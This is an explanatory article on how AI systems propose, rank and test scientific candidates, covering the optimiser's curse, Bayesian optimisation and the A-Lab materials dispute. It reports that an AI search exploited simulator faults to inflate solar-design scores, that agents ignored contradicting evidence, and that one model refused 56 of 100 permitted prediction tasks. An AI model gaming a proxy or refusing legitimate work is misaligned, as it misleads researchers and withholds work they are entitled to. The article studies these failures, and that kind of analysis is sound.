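A candidate can get the top score because it is good or because the proxy overestimates it. Usually both are partly true, so the top score tends to include a large error in the candidate's favour. Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse.

Suppose candidates' true quality follows a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of one point, and the proxy adds an independent random error with the same distribution. The proxy's validity is then about 0.71. The best-scoring of ten candidates scores 2.2 points on average, but half of that is error, so its true quality averages 1.1. The best-scoring of 1,000 averages a score of 4.6 and a true quality of 2.3, and the best-scoring of a million averages 6.9 and 3.4. A bigger search still finds better candidates, but the proxy overestimates their quality by more.

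If a proxy has rare but large errors, a bigger search can produce a worse result. Suppose one candidate in 10,000 is worthless but gets a perfect score because of a fault in the predictor, and no other candidate gets a perfect score. A search of 100 candidates has about a 1% chance of including one of these worthless candidates, while a search of 100,000 will include about ten, so one will almost certainly rank first. An AI system that adjusts its designs to raise their scores may find the fault much sooner than random sampling would.

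### How AI systems exploit flawed proxies

This happened in *Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search* (Brenner, Dorfman and Platt, 2026), which used an AI system to design three-dimensional solar panels. A language model wrote code that arranged the panels, a physics simulator calculated how much energy they would collect in a day, and the model revised the code to raise that figure.

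The first search found designs about four times as efficient as a flat panel, but some of their panels had nothing holding them up. The team added a check that every panel connected to the ground. The next search produced overlapping panels and slivers less than a millimetre wide. The simulator did not account for their shadows, so several panels could collect the same light in the simulation.

After further corrections, the best design collected 2.9% more energy than a published human design with the same panel area. That figure also comes from the simulator and covers only direct sunlight on one June day in Boston. The gain is small enough that a remaining error in the simulator could account for it.

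*AI Finds A Way* (2026) traces such failures to rules that designers don't state. A human engineer knows that panels need supports, but an AI agent only has to obey the rules in the program. In the solar project, a coding agent and a human expert found the faults by examining the designs. Floating panels are easy to spot, but a molecule that scores well because of an error in a toxicity predictor may look ordinary.

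Drug designers face the same problem. *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for chemistry, warns that these systems may produce molecules that score well but are unstable, toxic or hard to make. *Uncertainty-aware reinforcement learning for chemical language models* (2026) explains that a generator can drift towards molecules unlike those the predictor was trained on, where the predictor's scores are unreliable. The predictor's validity then falls as the search continues, whereas Scannell and Bosley's model keeps it fixed. For such a generator, extra searching may be worth even less than their model implies.

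One remedy is to make the generator account for the predictor's uncertainty. In the same work, this made the search more stable and reliable while still letting it explore high-scoring molecules. This approach helps only if the predictor is more uncertain where it is less accurate.

More searching helps when the predictor is good enough. *Graph Diffusion Transformers are In-Context Molecular Designers* (2025) reports that extra calls to a predictor improved designs for particular protein targets, which had plenty of training data. In a task based on the blood-pressure drug valsartan, the predictor had learned from too little data, and every optimisation method scored zero.

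### Combining proxies

Scannell proposes dealing with weak proxies by looking for what he calls "uncorrelated wrongness". If several proxies are wrong for different reasons, their errors partly cancel when a laboratory combines the scores.

Averaging four proxies that each have a validity of 0.5 gives a combined validity of about 0.76 if their errors are independent. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, the combined validity is only 0.59, and adding more proxies of the same kind cannot raise it above about 0.63. Predictors trained on the same cell assays will probably share many errors, even if different companies built them.

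Scannell's example is a group of compounds that protected nerve cells in 12 blinded, placebo-controlled studies. The studies covered mice, rats, pigs and macaques, with conditions ranging from crushed spines to inherited nerve disease. It would be surprising if all these animal models were misleading in the same way. But Scannell co-founded the company developing the compounds, and animals can all differ from people in the same way, which no combination of animal studies would reveal.

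Requiring a candidate to pass several tests in turn works less well than one might expect from averaging. In one of Scannell and Bosley's examples, a tenth of candidates are good and each test passes the top tenth. A single test with validity 0.9 needs 14 candidates for each good one it finds. Two tests with validity 0.7 need 33, and three with validity 0.6 need 70, because each extra test also rejects good candidates. A second test that mostly repeats the first and predicts the outcome poorly can lower the share of good candidates among those selected.

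In *Beyond the Score*, Tomarchio, Buccheri and Rescifina (2026) compared 20 ways of choosing molecules for testing. They used a learned predictor, a measure of similarity to known active molecules, and docking, a computer method that fits a molecule into a model of its target protein. For each of five proteins, they hid 50 known active molecules in a library of about 2,500 compounds, and every method had to choose the same number of compounds.

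With a selection limit of 5% of the library, the learned predictor alone found 81.6% of the active molecules. The best combination, which added similarity, found 83.2%. Adding docking didn't help. With a limit of 1%, the predictor alone did best, and 99% of the molecules it selected were active.

This is evidence that more proxies aren't always better, but it doesn't show that combining them is useless. The docking was run with standard settings and performed badly on its own. The learned predictor also had data on known active molecules for each protein, which a lab working on a new target may not have. Every method was used to predict activity against a protein, so the comparison can't show whether a combination would better predict benefit to patients.

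### Can AI improve the proxies themselves?

Better proxies have transformed drug research before. For years after the hepatitis C virus was discovered in 1989, it grew too poorly in cultured cells for researchers to test drugs that way. About a decade later, a laboratory created the replicon, a shortened viral genome that copies itself inside cells. It is less realistic than the full virus because it lacks the genes for the outer parts, but it includes the machinery that the new drugs needed to attack. According to Scannell and colleagues, researchers used replicons to develop the whole first wave of drugs that act directly on the virus and can now cure the infection.

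Scannell thinks AI could help build proxies like this, especially when companies start with good human data. But he told Lubroth that an AI system trained on results from unrealistic assays will only produce wrong answers faster.

Weston and colleagues offer some direct evidence that AI can get more valid answers from a flawed simulator. They gave nine models many versions of the heated-plate problem. Each model received one set of measurements, could order up to four more experiments, and had to give a 95% confidence range for each property. When the simulator lacked some of the physics, most models' ranges contained the true value 20% to 62% of the time, compared with 94% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 99% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

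The two best models, Astra and Fable, chose experiments in which the missing physics hardly mattered, such as heating the plate gently. They didn't succeed by giving wider ranges. Astra's ranges were similar to or narrower than those of Claude Opus 5.5, and its typical error was about 0.2%, compared with 17% for Opus. Opus came close to Astra's normal performance when it used 13 to 31 times more reasoning, so the weaker results were partly due to how much computing the models used.

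So AI can improve a proxy's validity as well as increase the number of candidates it screens, but in this case it needed new measurements to improve validity. Those measurements were unusually easy to get because the "real" plate was itself a more detailed simulation. The models could also choose conditions that suited their simpler simulation, whereas a drug developer can't change a patient's disease to suit the cell assay.

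## Deciding which candidates to test

Even after cheap screening, a laboratory usually has more candidates than it can afford to test. To choose among them, it has to estimate what each test is worth.

The value of a test is the expected gain from acting on its result, minus its cost. The gain is measured against the best the laboratory could do without the test, so a test that can't change the next decision produces no gain. For example, a chemist who will make a compound whatever a simulation predicts gains nothing by running the simulation.

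Suppose a $200,000 test has a 10% chance of revealing a drug worth $10 million, and the company would earn nothing from the drug without the test. The expected payoff is $1 million, or $800,000 after the cost of the test, so the company should run it. Another test costs $3 million and has a 2% chance of revealing a drug worth $100 million. Its expected payoff is $2 million, so running it would lose $1 million on average, even though the drug would be worth ten times as much.

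Those chances are estimates. The $200,000 test would still break even if its true chance of success were 2%, a fifth of the estimate. The $3 million test would be worth running if its chance were slightly above 3%, and few people can reliably tell a 2% chance from a 3% one.

A pilot study can make the expensive test worthwhile. Suppose a $100,000 pilot passes 80% of good candidates and 10% of bad ones, and the company runs the $3 million test only if the candidate passes. It would then run the larger test on about 11% of candidates, at an average cost of $342,000 per candidate piloted. The expected gain falls from $2 million to $1.6 million because the pilot sometimes rejects a good drug. After paying for both the pilot and the larger test, the company still gains about $1.16 million on average. Tomašev and colleagues recommend testing AI-generated ideas in stages like this, starting with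 computation and moving to small studies before full-scale ones.

With a fixed budget, a test with positive value may still be the wrong choice, because it can use up money needed for better ones. Suppose a company has $1 million and could run either five tests like the $200,000 one or a single $1 million test with a 5% chance of a $60 million success. The single test is worth $2 million, more than any one of the smaller tests, but the five together are worth $4 million. The company should therefore compare tests by expected gain per dollar.

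### Bayesian optimisation

These examples treat each candidate separately, but one result often says something about other candidates. If a reaction works badly at 80°C, it will probably work badly at 82°C too. Bayesian optimisation is a method for choosing experiments that makes use of such similarities. Wakabayashi and Otsuka (2026), in *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories*, describe it as a loop:

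1. The laboratory tests a few candidates to get started.
2. A statistical model uses the results to give every untested candidate a prediction and an uncertainty.
3. A rule combines the two into a score for each candidate.
4. The laboratory tests the candidate with the highest score.
5. The laboratory adds the result to its data, updates the model and returns to step 3.

The model is usually a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar conditions give similar results. Its uncertainty is small near conditions the laboratory has already tested and larger further away. For each candidate, it gives a bell curve of possible results with average *μ* and standard deviation *σ*.

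A common scoring rule is expected improvement, the average amount by which a candidate would beat the best result so far, *b*, counting any result below *b* as zero. The formula is:

expected improvement = (*μ* − *b*) × Φ(*z*) + *σ* × φ(*z*), where *z* = (*μ* − *b*) / *σ*

Here Φ(*z*) is the chance that the candidate beats *b*, and φ(*z*) is the height of the standard bell curve at *z*. A candidate can therefore score well if its prediction is high or its uncertainty is large. Dividing the score by the test's cost gives expected improvement per unit cost, which *Cost-aware Bayesian Optimization via the Pandora's Box Gittins Index* (2024) calls the most popular rule for tests with different costs.

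Suppose a chemist's best reaction so far yields 70%, and the chemist has three other sets of conditions to try. The last two columns are in percentage points of yield.

| Candidate | Predicted yield | Uncertainty (*σ*) | Cost of test | Expected improvement | Improvement per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 74% | 1 point | $1,000 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| B | 72% | 10 points | $2,000 | 5.1 | 2.5 |
| C | 68% | 10 points | $500 | 3.1 | 6.1 |

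A has the highest predicted yield and B the highest expected improvement, but C offers the most expected improvement for the money. The chemist therefore tests C first, although its predicted yield is below the 70% she already has.

Her next step depends on the result. Suppose that in the model, B and C have a correlation of 0.5 and A is unrelated to either. If C yields 60%, the prediction for B falls to 68% and its expected improvement to 2.5 points, so A is next. If C yields 80%, the prediction for B rises to 78% and A has almost no chance of beating the new best, so B is the better choice.

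To decide when to stop, she needs to know what a better yield is worth, which the score per dollar doesn't include. If each percentage point is worth $300, testing C has an expected gain of about $920 and costs $500, so it is worthwhile. If C then yields 80%, testing B would have an expected gain of about $760 but cost $2,000, so she should stop. *Cost-aware Stopping for Bayesian Optimization* (2025) makes this trade-off part of the goal by counting both the money spent on tests and the shortfall from the best possible result.

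Expected improvement looks only one test ahead, so a test that can't beat the current best scores zero, even if its result would show which of 50 other candidates is worth trying. Astudillo and Jiang (2021), in *Multi-Step Budgeted Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Evaluation Costs*, proved that expected improvement can do arbitrarily worse than the best plan that looks several steps ahead, and that dividing it by the cost of the test doesn't fix this. Planning further ahead takes more computing, which may be worthwhile when each test costs thousands of dollars.

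### Batches

Testing one candidate at a time makes the best use of each result, but it can be slow. If a test takes three weeks, 48 tests in a row take 144 weeks. Testing in batches of eight would take 18 weeks, but the laboratory would have to choose all eight candidates in a batch before seeing any of their results. If these less informed choices meant it needed 64 tests instead of 48, it would still finish in 24 weeks rather than 144.

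The 16 extra tests cost $3,200 at $200 a test, which is little to spend to save more than two years, but $3.2 million at $200,000 a test. Batching therefore helps when the time saved is worth more than the extra tests cost and the laboratory has the equipment to run each batch's tests at the same time.

The candidates in a batch should also differ from one another. Suppose two candidates each have a predicted yield of 70% and an uncertainty of 10 points. If their results are independent, the better one will average about 75.6%. If their results have a correlation of 0.9, the better one will average only 71.8%, so the second test adds little. One way to vary the batch is to pick candidates one at a time, treating each chosen test as if it had already returned its predicted result. This lowers the uncertainty of similar candidates and steers the next choice toward different ones.

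### Mixing cheap and costly measurements

A laboratory can also run a cheap measurement on some candidates and a costly one on others, then train a single model on both sets of results. *Best Practices for Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization in Materials and Molecular Research* (Sabanza-Gil, Barbano and colleagues, 2024) compared this approach with using the costly measurement alone. In three chemistry and materials problems, the cheap measurement cost 6.5% to 17% as much as the costly one and tracked it closely. Using both gave maximum savings of 56% to 68%.

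They then made the cheap measurement in one of these problems less accurate and raised its cost to half that of the costly one. With one scoring rule the discount shrank to 7%, and with expected improvement the mixture did worse than the costly measurement alone. As a rough guide, Sabanza-Gil and colleagues recommend mixing when the cheap measurement costs less than a tenth as much as the costly one and has an R² above 0.8, where R² is the share of the variation in the costly measurement that the cheap one accounts for. *Role of Multifidelity Data in Sequential Active Learning Materials Discovery Campaigns* (2023), which studied the band gap, an electronic property of materials, found the greatest benefit with about five cheap measurements for each costly one, when each cheap one cost at most 5% as much.

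An R² of 0.8 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.9, far above the 0.4 or 0.5 that might be realistic for a proxy in drug research. Weaker proxies can still serve as filters if they use almost none of the budget, since the guideline is for measurements that use a noticeable part of it.

*Scaling Science* (Ding, 2026) proposes a system that would choose a candidate and a way of evaluating it together, weighing scientific value, reliability and cost, instead of sending every candidate through the same sequence of screens.

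### Pooling samples

Pooling means mixing several samples and testing them together. If the mixture is negative, the laboratory can discard all of them after one test. If it is positive, the laboratory tests each sample separately. The economist Robert Dorfman worked out the arithmetic in 1943 for syphilis tests on army recruits. With pools of *k* samples and a base rate of *p*, the average number of tests is:

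tests per sample = 1/*k* + 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

At a base rate of 1%, testing 1,000 samples in pools of ten takes about 196 tests, a saving of 80%. At 11%, the best pool size is four and the saving is 38%. Above about 31%, so many pools test positive that pooling saves nothing.

Pooling therefore helps when good candidates are rare, provided that the test can still detect one good sample among several bad ones. Diluting a weakly active compound may hide its effect, and a toxic compound could kill the cells before another can work. Clinical trials can't use pooling, because patients can't take ten experimental drugs at once.

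### How well AI systems rank candidates

All these methods except pooling need a prediction for each candidate. A Gaussian process can supply one when candidates differ in measurable ways, such as temperature, but the difference between two explanations of a disease is harder to measure. To choose between candidates like these, laboratories have relied on expert judgement, and some now ask AI systems.

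Gary Peltz, a researcher at Stanford University, compared his own choices with Co-Scientist's while looking for treatments for liver fibrosis, the scarring that can lead to cirrhosis. Google DeepMind reports that two of the three drugs Co-Scientist picked worked in human liver cells, and neither of Peltz's two did. According to *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis* (Guan, Cui and colleagues, 2025), the study actually compared drug targets. The team tested five drugs for the three targets Co-Scientist suggested. Four of the drugs, covering two of the targets, blocked scarring without harming the cells. The team also tested one drug for each of Peltz's two targets, and neither reduced scarring.

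We can learn very little from five choices. If exactly two of the five targets worked and the targets had been divided at random, Co-Scientist's three would include both 30% of the time. Even if all three of its targets had worked and neither of Peltz's had, chance would produce that split one time in ten. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* also reports that experts selected the three hypotheses from the system's top-ranked ones, so the result partly reflects human judgement.

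The test was also a proxy for how patients would respond. The team used organoids, miniature liver-like tissues grown from stem cells, and added each drug at the same time as the signal that causes scarring. This can show that a drug prevents scars from forming, but many patients already have scars. Peltz had chosen one of his targets because drugs against it reduced liver fibrosis in two mouse models. The organoid results conflicted with the mouse results, and it isn't certain that organoids better predict how patients will respond.

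Tu, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger comparison in *Science Prediction Universe*. They gave AI agents 116 tasks based on real experiments, 16 of them unpublished. One task was to rank 13 versions of a chemical reaction by yield. Agents could search the web and run calculations for up to eight hours, but they weren't allowed to look up the results.

Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average rank correlation with the measured order on the 100 public tasks, 0.478, but it refused 56 of them. GPT-6 Astra completed all 100 and scored 0.431. Across all scored runs, the typical ranking put 64% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. Tu and colleagues chose many of the public tasks partly for their difficulty, so agents might do better on ordinary ones. On the unpublished tasks, which they didn't choose for difficulty, the models that completed at least nine had average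 correlations between 0.21 and 0.41.

A correlation of 0.43 is still useful. If predictions and results both follow bell curves, the top-ranked candidate will on average exceed the mean by a little under half as much as the true best candidate does. Average cost per run ranged from $0.22 to $66 depending on the model, less than most laboratory tests. GPT-6 Astra took nearly five times as long at its highest effort setting as at medium, but scored no better.

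Asking several models may not help much either. Their rankings had an average correlation of 0.52 with one another but only 0.33 with the measurements, so they often made the same mistakes. Accuracy also varied widely with the question. On one unpublished task, all the models ranked battery electrolytes almost perfectly by how well they conduct ions. But when the models ranked the same kind of electrolytes by the range of voltages the electrolytes withstand, the correlations with the measurements ranged from −0.55 to 0.07.

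A laboratory therefore needs to know when to trust a ranking. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) asked models and human experts to predict the results of 405 experiments and to rate how predictable each one was. The experts' overall accuracy was about 20%, but it rose from about 5% on the experiments they rated least predictable to about 80% on those they rated most predictable. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% whatever rating they gave. Newer models have since replaced those in the study, but the result shows why a good average score isn't enough. Expected improvement depends on the uncertainty as well as the prediction, so a wrong uncertainty estimate can lead a laboratory to pay for the wrong test.

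Specialised training can greatly improve rankings. In Tomarchio and colleagues' comparison, almost all of the trained predictor's top 25 molecules were active. Docking found about four active molecules in the same number of tests, and random choice would have found one in every two sets of 25. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trained small language models on pairs of AI research ideas with known results. The trained models then picked the better idea more often than much larger general models did. Computer experiments supply thousands of such results to train on, but a laboratory working on a new disease may have only a few.

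### Do AI systems reject wrong hypotheses?

Choosing tests well also requires learning from the ones that fail. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) studied this in more than 25,000 runs by AI agents. They built the agents by pairing three language models with two kinds of agent software, and gave them tasks in eight areas, including identifying unknown chemicals and working out hidden electrical circuits. One of the three models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then labelled the steps in the agents' written reasoning, such as proposing a hypothesis, testing it or changing a belief.

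In 68% of the records, an agent gathered evidence and then ignored it. In 53%, it made a claim without testing it. Only 26% showed an agent revising a belief because evidence contradicted it. This figure somewhat overstates the problem, because an agent whose first idea is right has no need to revise it. Ignoring evidence is harder to excuse, and agents did so even in 60% of the records from tasks that required forming and testing hypotheses.

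The three models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS, are now old, but more recent work found a similar weakness. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence* (2026) altered biological data so that they no longer supported the expected answer. Claude agents often noticed that the evidence was missing, yet their answers still earned 77% of the benchmark's credit. They also often kept their original answers when the evidence was reversed. A scientist might reasonably distrust data that contradict established biology, but most of the agents that kept the original answer never mentioned a conflict.

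AI systems also rarely propose that an effect doesn't exist. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 26 models generate hypotheses from the background of recent papers, then collected 25,139 sets of ratings from 6,749 scientists who had written those papers. Every model proposed hypotheses of "no effect" less often than the scientists did in their own papers. AI models also rated the hypotheses, and their ratings had a correlation of at most 0.35 with the scientists'. The scientists' ratings are opinions, though, and tended to favor ideas that resembled their own, so the low correlation doesn't prove that the AI judges were wrong about nature.

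Peltz's result shows that an AI system can suggest good targets, but such a system could still be bad at abandoning poor ones. A laboratory could have a language model propose candidates and a separate statistical model update their scores after each test. In the yield example, a bad result for C lowers the score for B even if the system that proposed B does not account for that result.

### Sharing scarce laboratory time

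The choices discussed so far are about how one laboratory spends its own budget. If thousands of AI agents at different institutions want the same instruments, somebody also has to decide whose tests go first. Many scientists already struggle to get enough time at research facilities, according to Google DeepMind.

Tomašev and colleagues, writing in September 2026, propose markets in which agents bid for laboratory time, so that an agent whose test has a high expected value could outbid one whose test has a low value. If each resource were sold separately, an agent might pay for spectrometer time and then fail to get the chemicals it needs. They therefore suggest combinatorial auctions, in which an agent bids for a package of resources and pays only if it gets all of them.

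Prediction markets would help decide which ideas to test. AI agents would stake credits on whether a proposal will work, and the market price would estimate its chances. Markets with human traders have predicted fairly well which published experiments other researchers could replicate. But markets work best when traders make different mistakes, and Tu and colleagues' results suggest that AI agents make many of the same ones. A thousand agents running on similar models could therefore produce a price that implies high confidence, even though together they have little more information than one of them.

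The proposal would also pay laboratories for negative results. If five other laboratories would each have run the same failed $10,000 test, sharing the result saves them $50,000 in total. Data on failures can improve predictions too. Ding cites a study in which a model trained on past attempts to make materials, including failed ones, recommended conditions that worked 89% of the time, compared with 78% for conditions chosen by experts. The comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from the failures.

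Selling a negative result is awkward because a buyer who hears that a molecule failed no longer needs to pay. Tomašev and colleagues suggest a registry that stores a coded fingerprint of each experiment's settings. An agent planning the same experiment would find a match and pay to see the result. To discourage laboratories from inventing failures or running pointless experiments for the fees, each seller would put down a deposit and lose it if an audit found cheating. Rich laboratories could afford these deposits more easily. Some experiments would still be worth repeating, since contamination or a faulty instrument can make a good candidate fail.

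The main objection to these markets is that money can't measure everything that makes a test worth running. Suppose a $200,000 test has a 10% chance of finding a drug for a tropical disease whose patients could pay only $1 million in total. By the earlier calculation, the test is worth minus $100,000, no matter how many lives the drug might save. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that not all outcomes can be reduced to economic value, and that without intervention a market would favour tests for diseases whose patients can pay.

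One of their remedies is for governments or charities to promise to buy a drug if it succeeds. If they guaranteed $3 million in sales, the same test would be worth $100,000 and an agent would have a reason to bid for it. But someone would first have to decide how much those patients' health should count, because an auction can't determine that.

Basic research is harder to price because its uses may take decades to appear. Tomašev and colleagues suggest rewarding it once its importance is clear, and letting investors buy a share of any future reward so that the laboratory has money now. They admit that nobody has an objective way to measure a scientific idea's impact, even afterwards, and they expect public grants to remain necessary.

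## Making a predicted material and proving it was made

After choosing a candidate, a laboratory must make it and then identify what it has made. Both steps are hard for crystals, which AI systems can propose by the million. In 2023 Merchant and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented GNoME, an AI system for predicting new inorganic crystals. *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that GNoME predicted up to 2.2 million stable crystals. About 380,000 still counted as stable after the DeepMind team compared the new crystals with one another. At publication, laboratories had made only several hundred of the structures that AI had identified as stable, according to *From prediction to realization*.

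*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes how the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, tried to make a much smaller set, a few dozen predicted compounds. One was CaFe₂P₂O₉, which contains calcium, iron, phosphorus and oxygen.

### Estimating whether a crystal is stable

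A crystal is stable if its atoms can't lower their energy by rearranging into other compounds. Chemists usually estimate that energy with density functional theory (DFT), an approximate form of quantum mechanics. DFT calculates the energy from the electron density, the amount of electronic charge at each point in the crystal, because tracking how every electron affects every other would take far too much computing.

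The chemist then compares this energy with that of every mixture of known compounds containing the same elements in the same proportions. If no mixture has a lower energy, the crystal is on the "convex hull", the set of lowest-energy compounds. A crystal above the hull could release energy by breaking up, although some, such as diamond, last indefinitely. The A-Lab team accepted targets on the hull or less than 10 meV (thousandths of an electronvolt) per atom above it. For comparison, an atom's typical heat energy at room temperature is about 25 meV.

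Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) write in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that a DFT calculation takes hours, whereas an attempt to make the material can take months. That makes DFT a useful filter, but its errors can be much larger than 10 meV. It places LaMnO₃, a compound that many laboratories have made, 120 meV above the hull. An error in one compound's energy also changes how stable competing compounds appear. The A-Lab never made YbMoO₄, and Szymanski and colleagues traced the failure to a poor approximation for ytterbium, which made the well-known oxide Yb₂O₃ look too unstable and YbMoO₄ look stable by comparison.

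Databases of DFT results also often disagree. *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues, 2026) checked 31 predicted compounds that appear in more than one database. Fourteen were below the hull in one database and above it in another.

Even if the calculated energies were exact, they would leave out the effects of temperature and disorder. The databases describe crystals at absolute zero, while chemists make most of these materials in furnaces. The databases also assume that each element has its own set of positions. In real crystals, two elements often share the same positions at random, and heat makes this disorder more likely. About half the entries in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), a standard record of known crystals, have some disorder of this kind.

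### Finding a recipe

A chemist can know that a crystal has a favourable energy without knowing how to make it. The A-Lab uses solid-state synthesis, mixing powders and heating them until they react. *Autonomous decision making for solid-state synthesis of inorganic materials* (2023) warns that there is no clear roadmap for doing this with a new material, and that many attempts may still fail.

Szymanski and colleagues trained their software on 33,343 recipes from 24,304 publications. For each target material, the software proposes a temperature and up to five starting mixtures based on recipes for similar materials. If none works, a second program uses the failed results to choose new mixtures.

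For CaFe₂P₂O₉, the first four mixtures turned glassy at 1,100 °C. At 800 °C they formed calcium phosphate and iron phosphate. Combining these into the target would release only 8 meV per atom, so the software looked for ingredients that might react in a different order. One new mixture formed a different intermediate compound at 900 °C, and turning that into the target would release 77 meV per atom. At 1,000 °C this mixture produced a sample that was 75% CaFe₂P₂O₉. By then the robots had heated 13 samples for this target, according to the supplement by Szymanski and colleagues.

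Heating takes most of the time needed to make and test a sample in the A-Lab. Robots mix each sample for nine minutes, then load up to eight samples into a furnace. The furnace takes about three hours to reach 1,000 °C and stays at that temperature for four more before the samples can cool. The final X-ray scan takes eight minutes. In 17 days, the lab tested 353 recipes, and 30% of them produced their target.

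A failed attempt doesn't show that a material is impossible to make. Of the 17 targets that the A-Lab didn't obtain, 11 involved reactions that were too slow. People reground those samples or heated them to higher temperatures and reported two more successes. Three other targets probably failed because of errors in the DFT calculations, in which case no change of recipe would help.

The A-Lab tested about six recipes per target. Berkeley Lab gives the A-Lab's capacity as 100 to 200 samples a day. At 200 a day, trying six recipes for each of GNoME's 380,000 most stable crystals would take about 31 years. The A-Lab couldn't attempt many of these crystals, because it handles powders in open air and its team excluded toxic, radioactive and very rare elements.

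### Identifying the product

Chemists usually use X-ray diffraction to find out what a furnace has produced. Layers of atoms in a crystal reflect X-rays strongly at certain angles, which depend on the spacing between the layers. These reflections appear as peaks on a graph, and the pattern of peaks roughly identifies the compound. If the powder contains several compounds, their peaks overlap.

Chemists then use Rietveld refinement to test an interpretation. They propose a list of compounds, calculate the pattern those compounds should produce, and adjust details such as atomic spacing and the amount of each compound until the calculated pattern matches the measured one as closely as possible.

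The A-Lab automated both steps, using a neural network to propose the compounds and another program to carry out the refinement. For a predicted compound, the network had no measured pattern to learn from, only one calculated from DFT. DFT overestimates crystal volume by about 4% on average, which shifts the peaks, so the team trained further models to correct the sizes. The refinement program was trained on eight patterns of a single compound, Li₂MnO₃, with a reward for matching the calculated curve to the measured one. The team evaluated it on three mixtures of two other compounds.

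Different crystals can have almost the same diffraction pattern, so a close match doesn't prove that a chemist made the predicted material. Leeman and colleagues argue that a chemist who claims to have made a new material must also show that known materials fit the data less well.

### The A-Lab dispute

The original A-Lab paper, published in *Nature* in November 2023, reported that the laboratory had made 41 novel compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days, a success rate of 71%. Robert Palgrave, a materials chemist at University College London, soon raised "very serious problems" on X, according to Chemistry World (2024). Leslie Schoop, a chemist at Princeton University, joined Palgrave and others for a full reanalysis, which became Leeman and colleagues' paper.

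Leeman and colleagues didn't have the original data files, so they reconstructed the diffraction patterns from the published graphs. Their paper covers 43 compounds, including two that had needed human help. The original team had classed 36 of the 43 as full successes, meaning the target made up more than half the sample. Leeman and colleagues found at least one of four problems in 35 of those 36.

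| Problem | Compounds affected | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The calculated pattern fits the data very badly | 18 | KMn₃O₆, where the fit misses major peaks |
| The team fitted a different structure from the predicted one | 8 | Mg₃NiO₄, predicted as ordered but fitted as disordered |
| No evidence of the predicted order, and chemists already knew a disordered version | 24 | MgTi₂NiO₆, where magnesium and nickel probably share positions |
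| The compound was already in the literature | 3 | MgTi₄(PO₄)₆, which chemists reported in 1993 |

The lack of evidence that the atoms in the A-Lab's samples were in the predicted order mattered most. The DFT databases had listed many known disordered compounds in an ordered form, which made them look new. The A-Lab's compounds could count as new only if they had the predicted order; otherwise, the robots had remade known materials. Five of the targets were close relatives of Naples yellow, a pigment that the ancient Egyptians used.

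X-ray diffraction often can't distinguish the two versions. One of the Naples yellow relatives contains tin and antimony, which are neighbours in the periodic table and scatter X-rays almost equally. For MgV₄Cu₃O₁₄, the predicted order would produce an extra peak at 9.3 degrees, but the A-Lab's scans began at 10 degrees.

Leeman and colleagues concluded that the A-Lab had made three compounds as predicted, none of them new. They found the diffraction data alone convincing only for CaFe₂P₂O₉. Mineralogists described that compound in 2023 as a natural mineral, crocobelonite, in a paper published after the A-Lab team had submitted its own.

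Gerbrand Ceder, who leads the A-Lab, replied to Palgrave's first criticisms in December 2023. He acknowledged that a human could do a better refinement but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve. VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science* reports that the reply included new evidence that the samples contained the right ingredients. This evidence couldn't settle whether the materials were new, because a disordered crystal has the same ingredients as an ordered one.

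*Nature* published a correction on 19 January 2026. In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2026) made these changes:

- "Novel" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. The title now refers to "inorganic materials" instead of "novel materials".
- They removed one compound, Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈, because the training data had included it by mistake. That left 40 reported successes out of 57 targets.
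- They reanalysed the patterns by hand and confirmed 36 of the 40. For the other four, X-ray diffraction alone was inconclusive. Reviewers checked this new analysis.

The corrected success rate is therefore 36 out of 57, or 63%. The supplement now also lists earlier reports of the same or closely related compounds for many of the targets.

The critics were right about novelty, but most of the A-Lab's successes still count under a looser definition of success than the critics used. Szymanski and colleagues count a target as made if the sample contains the ordered crystal or a partly disordered version, even alongside prominent by-products. Leeman and colleagues would call many of the same samples known compounds. The two groups also disagree about some of the data. Szymanski and colleagues say each of the 36 patterns can be fitted well only if the target is included, whereas Leeman and colleagues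 matched many of them to known materials.

More X-ray data of the same kind might not resolve this. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) recommends that automated laboratories confirm their products with an independent type of measurement. Neutron diffraction, for example, can distinguish some elements that scatter X-rays almost identically.

### When the robot works but the reading is wrong

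The A-Lab's machinery was fairly reliable. Over 18 months and 2,455 samples, about 3.9% of operations had a mechanical or communication problem, and broken crucibles destroyed about 0.5% of the samples. The team's recount found that the data couldn't support four of the 40 successes claimed by the automated analysis, and the critics' count is far higher.

Reading errors are also harder to notice than mechanical ones. If a robot arm fails to pick up a crucible, the task pauses until somebody fixes it, but if software misreads a pattern as a success, the laboratory stops looking for a better recipe. The A-Lab also records the reactions it observes and uses them to rule out later recipes, so one misreading could affect other targets. An output gate that accepted the laboratory's own reports would have let all these errors through.

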